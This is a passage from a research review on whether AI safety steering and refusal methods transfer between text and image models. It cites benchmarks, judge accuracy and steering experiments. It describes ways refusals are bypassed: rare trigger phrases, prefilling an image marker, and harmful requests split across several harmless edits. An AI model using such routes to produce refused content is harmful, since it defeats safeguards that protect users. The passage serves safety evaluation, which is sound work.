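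That is odd, because the safe and unsafe prompts are so alike. If a neuron varies by about the same amount on both sets, its slope should be close to 1, and Linear-AcT should be nearly the same as a difference of means.

In one of the paper's toy examples, the unsafe points form a wide, flat oval and the safe points a tall, thin one with the same centre. Linear-AcT's formula can turn one oval into the other without rotation. If the unsafe oval has a spread of 4 across and 1 up, and the safe oval has 1 across and 4 up, the formula gives the required slopes of 1/4 across and 4 up. Yet the paper reports that Linear-AcT squashed the points into a thin line because it can't rotate. The version of Linear-AcT in this comparison may therefore differ from the original in some way that matters.

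The breadth of the safety task is a weaker explanation. Unsafe content covers far more than one painting style, but Linear-AcT's CLIP score on Infinity was still only 0.15 when the task covered only sexual content.

CAT also had an advantage unrelated to its curved map, because only CAT was trained with the term that protects safe activations. Without that term or a gate, its CLIP score on Infinity was 0.08, about as bad as Linear-AcT's. The score was 0.18 with the protective term and a lower strength, and 0.32 when the box gate was added. On Infinity, then, choosing which activations to leave alone mattered more than using a curved map. On Z-Image, the curved map scored 0.34 even without the protective term or the gate, compared with 0.25 for the trained affine map.

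Running Linear-AcT on Z-Image with different layers, or on FLUX.1-schnell with the new safety prompts, would help to separate these causes, but neither study did so. Whatever the cause, a developer could not have predicted the problem from the good results on Gemma2-2B. A poor result on text can also be misleading. In the MidSteer experiments, plain steering failed to make Llama-2 less toxic but removed much of the violence from SDXL's images.

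### Comparing the damage

One rough way to compare a loss on MMLU with a loss in CLIP score is to measure each as a share of the drop from a normal score to a useless one. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and Activation Transport's loss of 1.8 points on Gemma2-2B is about 6% of the drop to that level. On Z-Image, ungated Linear-AcT produced output close to noise, with a CLIP score of 0.08. With that score as the floor, a fall from 0.35 to 0.22 is 48% of the drop. On Infinity, with a floor of 0.07, the loss in CLIP score is 65% of the drop.

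Neither MMLU nor CLIP scores are very informative by themselves. A model can answer an MMLU question with a single letter, so the score could fail to reflect a decline in its longer writing. The same average CLIP score could result from every image getting somewhat worse or from a gate that opens by mistake and ruins half of them, and users would experience these very differently.

MS-COCO captions are also an easy test of harmless use, because few of them come near the boundary. A picture of two boxers touching gloves or a swimmer in a bikini is much more likely to open the gate by mistake. The safe halves of the new prompt pairs would test this well.

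### What the judge can recognise

An attack success rate depends on the judge. According to *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google trained the classifier on three kinds of image: sexually explicit, dangerous, and violent or gory. Users can write other policies for it, but Google didn't tune it for them. Hate and humiliation make up six of the 23 subcategories in the CAT study. One prompt describes a student tripping in a crowded corridor while others laugh, a scene with no nudity, weapon or blood. This gap may partly explain why ShieldGemma 2 flagged only about a third of the images that the unsteered generators made from openly unsafe prompts. A safety method could leave most of the humiliation in place and still get an excellent score.

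The classifier also isn't meant to catch harm that comes from text and images together, such as a harmless photograph that becomes an insult once it contains a caption. It doesn't cover everything people find harmful, either. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) asked students in Ghana, Nigeria and India to find failures in image generators. The students found harms that existing safety frameworks leave out, such as violations of religious norms and ominous symbols. For example, some participants in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft.

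Other classifiers vary widely in how often they agree with people. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. Three automatic classifiers matched those labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images.

Text judges also make mistakes, but their errors seem smaller. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) compared automatic safety labels with the majority view of three people and found agreement on 86% of captions and 81% of images. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), Peng, Xu and colleagues replaced their judge with a much larger model from the same family. The share of generated text judged unsafe hardly changed (21.7% to 22.2%), but the share for edited images rose from 36.0% to 42.3%. A five-percentage-point improvement might therefore be meaningful on text, while on images it might depend on which judge was used.

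### Harm that isn't in any one part

Toxic text often contains words that a classifier can pick out and a steering vector can make less likely. An unsafe picture may contain nothing that is harmful on its own. For example, a student, a corridor and laughing faces are each harmless, but a generator can arrange them into a harmful scene. Harmless words can also combine into harmful text, but averaging over patches makes this kind of harm especially hard to detect in images.

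An unsafe request can also be spread over several harmless parts. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, built a safety test for unified multimodal models around this idea. They began with descriptions of unsafe results and wrote several kinds of request for each. A user might ask the model to produce the picture directly, edit a harmless photograph, combine two harmless ones, or reach the result through several small edits. Other requests led to unsafe text. The test has 6,802 requests of seven kinds. Three language models judge the results, and their average ratings correlated closely with human ratings (0.96).

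The table shows the share of unsafe results for some of the models:

| Model | Image from a prompt | Edited image | Image after several edits | Text from a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 31.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 53.9% | 36.4% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | 60.2% | 54.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 17.4% | 44.3% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 40.2% | 19.4% | 43.1% |
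| Show-o | 60.6% | Not supported | Not supported | 15.5% |
| Show-o2 | 65.8% | Not supported | Not supported | 54.1% |

GPT-5 was about four times as likely to produce unsafe output when prompted for an image as when prompted for text. It did worst when combining photographs, where 34.8% of the results were unsafe. A developer who tested only its text would have greatly overestimated its safety.

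The researchers describe image tasks as "consistently more vulnerable than text-output tasks", but OmniGen2 and Nexus-GEN had much lower rates after several edits than in text, possibly because they failed to carry out the edits. The image and text tasks also start from different sets of unsafe descriptions, so the comparison is looser than the design suggests. The row for Gemini combines two models, one for images and one for text.

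Still, text results were somewhat useful for ranking models. Twelve of the systems generated both images and text from prompts, and their rankings by unsafe share on the two tasks had a correlation of about 0.84. Show-o was the main exception, ranking second safest on text but seventh on images. The unsafe rate of its successor, Show-o2, was more than three times Show-o's on text but only five points higher on images.

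Show-o's low rate of unsafe answers in text may have little to do with safety training. On the benchmark's image-to-text task, none of its answers were unsafe, but its average risk rating was 1.00. On this scale a refusal scores 0 and a harmless answer scores 1, so it wasn't refusing. It probably wasn't capable of giving a harmful answer, and this kind of safety can disappear as soon as a developer improves the model.

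### A second benchmark disagrees

Peng and colleagues tested many of the same models with different requests and got a different order. They report the share of results that were safe:

| Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 17.3% | 70.8% |
| JanusFlow | 16.2% | 76.2% |
| Janus-Pro | 63.5% | 66.2% |
| Tar-1.5B | 87.6% | 68.7% |

By this measure, Emu3 and JanusFlow were far safer on images than on text, and Janus-Pro was slightly safer. In UniSAFE, Janus-Pro was less safe on images. But none of the open models in Peng and colleagues' test refused any request for an image, so the safe images must have come from models failing to draw what the prompt asked for, or from requests that didn't lead to anything the judge considered harmful.

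Even within one model, the kinds of harm it handled well depended on whether it was producing text or images. When answering questions about pictures, BAGEL gave safe responses to 62.3% of requests involving physical or mental harm but only 19.4% of those involving unethical activities. When generating images, it did better on unethical activities (66.7%) than on physical or mental harm (30.0%). Its images were safest for requests involving private information (82.2%), though Peng and colleagues suggest that it may just be bad at drawing recognisable people.

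Converting a language model into a unified model may also undo its safety training. Qwen2.5-7B gave safe responses to 98.1% of harmful text requests, but BAGEL and Tar-7B, two unified models built on it, did so for only 51.4% and 66.0%. On these requests, Qwen2.5-7B assigned a total probability of 94% to opening words that lead to a refusal, compared with 17% for Tar-7B and almost zero for BAGEL. A safety test of the original language model was therefore a poor guide even to the unified models' text responses.

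### Refusing in words

A unified model can learn to refuse a request without losing the ability to draw what it refuses. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson et al., 2025) demonstrated this using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. The researchers taught Janus-Pro that the rare phrase "secondary balance units" refers to feet, then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet. The model refused 89% of requests in ordinary words but only 24% of those with the rare phrase. It still drew feet when the researchers started its response with the marker that opens an image, which kept it from refusing in words.

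In another experiment, the researchers trained Janus-Pro and a second model, Harmon, to draw 600 invented people from their names. The portraits had the right hair, eyes and accessories, but when the researchers asked about those features in words, the models did little better than guessing. An audit that uses written questions to test a model's knowledge of a dangerous object could therefore find nothing, even if the model can draw the object accurately.

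These experiments changed weights, but they are most relevant to steering that makes a model refuse. Such steering could reduce harmful text but have no effect once image generation has begun. Steering the image tokens acts on the picture directly, so it doesn't depend on the model refusing.

### When the image is the input

Many models accept images but produce only text. Their failures differ from those of image generators because the unsafe output is still text, but these models provide a cleaner test of whether a safety direction keeps its meaning when the input changes.

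In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four such models 972 harmful requests in two versions, one in text alone and one combining text with an image. Two other language models judged that the two versions had the same intent in at least 97% of the unsafe pairs. Qwen2.5-VL refused 82.0% of the text versions but only 49.8% of the versions with images. For LLaVA, an older model, the figures were 41.6% and 0.6%. When the models didn't refuse, they usually addressed the harmful request, so misunderstanding it wasn't the main problem.

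The researchers then computed a refusal direction from text alone by subtracting the mean activations for harmless requests from those for harmful requests that the models refused. This direction still controlled refusal when requests included images. When the researchers added it to the activations for harmless requests with images, the models refused between 68% and 92% of those requests. The models refused at most 8% when the activations were moved just as far in the opposite direction, and at most 18% when they were moved at right angles to it.

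What changed was how far along this direction the activations lay. Roughly, a model refuses if

$$(h - \mu_m)\cdot \hat d > \tau_m$$

where $\hat d$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, $\mu_m$ is the average activation for harmless inputs of type $m$ (text only or with an image), and $\tau_m$ is the threshold for that type. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of the harmful text requests were beyond the text threshold, but only 42.6% of the versions with images were beyond theirs. Zhang and colleagues measured each threshold separately, by steering 20 harmless inputs of that type until the model began to refuse and taking the median distance.

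They used the result to retrain the models with 200 pairs of requests. This retraining needed images, even though the direction came from text. It raised refusal rates on held-out unsafe inputs from between 25% and 61% to at least 99%, and lowered average accuracy on MMBench, a test of ordinary image understanding, by only about one point.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also found that refusal directions from text work on images without any multimodal training data. Stronger steering made models such as Qwen3-VL refuse more unsafe images, but also more safe ones. At a strength of 2, Gemma 3 became less safe. A strength that works well on text may therefore need adjusting for images.

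Adding an image can have opposite effects on refusals in related models. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), adding a harmful image to a harmful text request lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful text requests without an image, and more with any image, even a blank one.

### How much is a result in one modality worth?

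Text results are most reliable for deciding whether a method is worth trying on images. A language model is usually quicker to test than an image generator, and a difference of means has now worked on toxicity, artistic styles and unsafe images. There is also a direct reason to expect some success when the generator takes its prompt from a language model, because Poppi and colleagues reduced unsafe images with directions from separate language models. Judging by the rankings in UniSAFE, a model that does badly on text is also likely to do badly on images.

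The case against trusting such a transfer is that a developer needs to know before release how strong the steering must be, which harms remain, and how many harmless requests it spoils. All of these depend on the new model's layers, the new outputs and the new judge. Linear-AcT's small loss on MMLU didn't predict its collapse on Z-Image. A low unsafe rate doesn't predict much either unless we know whether the model refused, steered away from the harm, or produced bad output.

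Success on images doesn't establish that a method will work on text either, as plain steering of Llama-2 showed. An image method can get a good safety score by blurring whatever the judge detects, whereas a language model that avoids offensive words can still give dangerous instructions in polite language. So a method that does well in one modality is worth testing in the other, but it shouldn't be trusted there until it has been tested.

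### Tests for the second modality

A developer who moves a safety method from text to images, or back, would need at least these tests:

- **A new search for layers and strength.** The developer should refit the method and measure safety and quality at several strengths, since the best setting for one model can ruin another. Leaving some prompts out of this search avoids choosing the setting that happens to suit the test.
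- **Simple comparisons.** These should include no steering, a plain difference of means, and a random vector of the same length. If the random vector removes nearly as much unsafe content, the method may work mainly by damaging the output.
- **Harmless requests close to the boundary.** For images, these might be a medical drawing, a boxing match or a classical nude, and for text, a question about medicine doses or a crime novel. Ordinary captions and exam questions are still useful, but they rarely trigger a gate by mistake.
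- **Several kinds of unsafe request.** Some should be direct, some should combine harmless parts, and some should use unusual words or several turns. Whole situations should be absent from the training data.
- **Deliberate attacks.** People can sometimes recover concepts that a method appeared to have erased. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, provide a useful model for this test. They try several sets of attack prompts and measure image quality on harmless prompts alongside them, because a fixed correction can be too weak to stop an attack and still strong enough to distort a harmless picture.
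- **Separate counts for refusals, broken outputs and harmful outputs.** Zhang and colleagues do this when they attack their own method. In one attack on LLaVA, 55% of the responses were refusals, 25% were broken and 20% were harmful. A single safety score would have combined the first two.
- **More than one judge, and people.** The judges should cover every category that the method is supposed to remove, and people should check a sample from each, including outputs that the judges called safe.
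- **Enough prompts.** Even if a developer finds no unsafe outputs among 230, the true rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 1.3%. For a service that handles a million such requests a day, that would mean up to 13,000 unsafe outputs.
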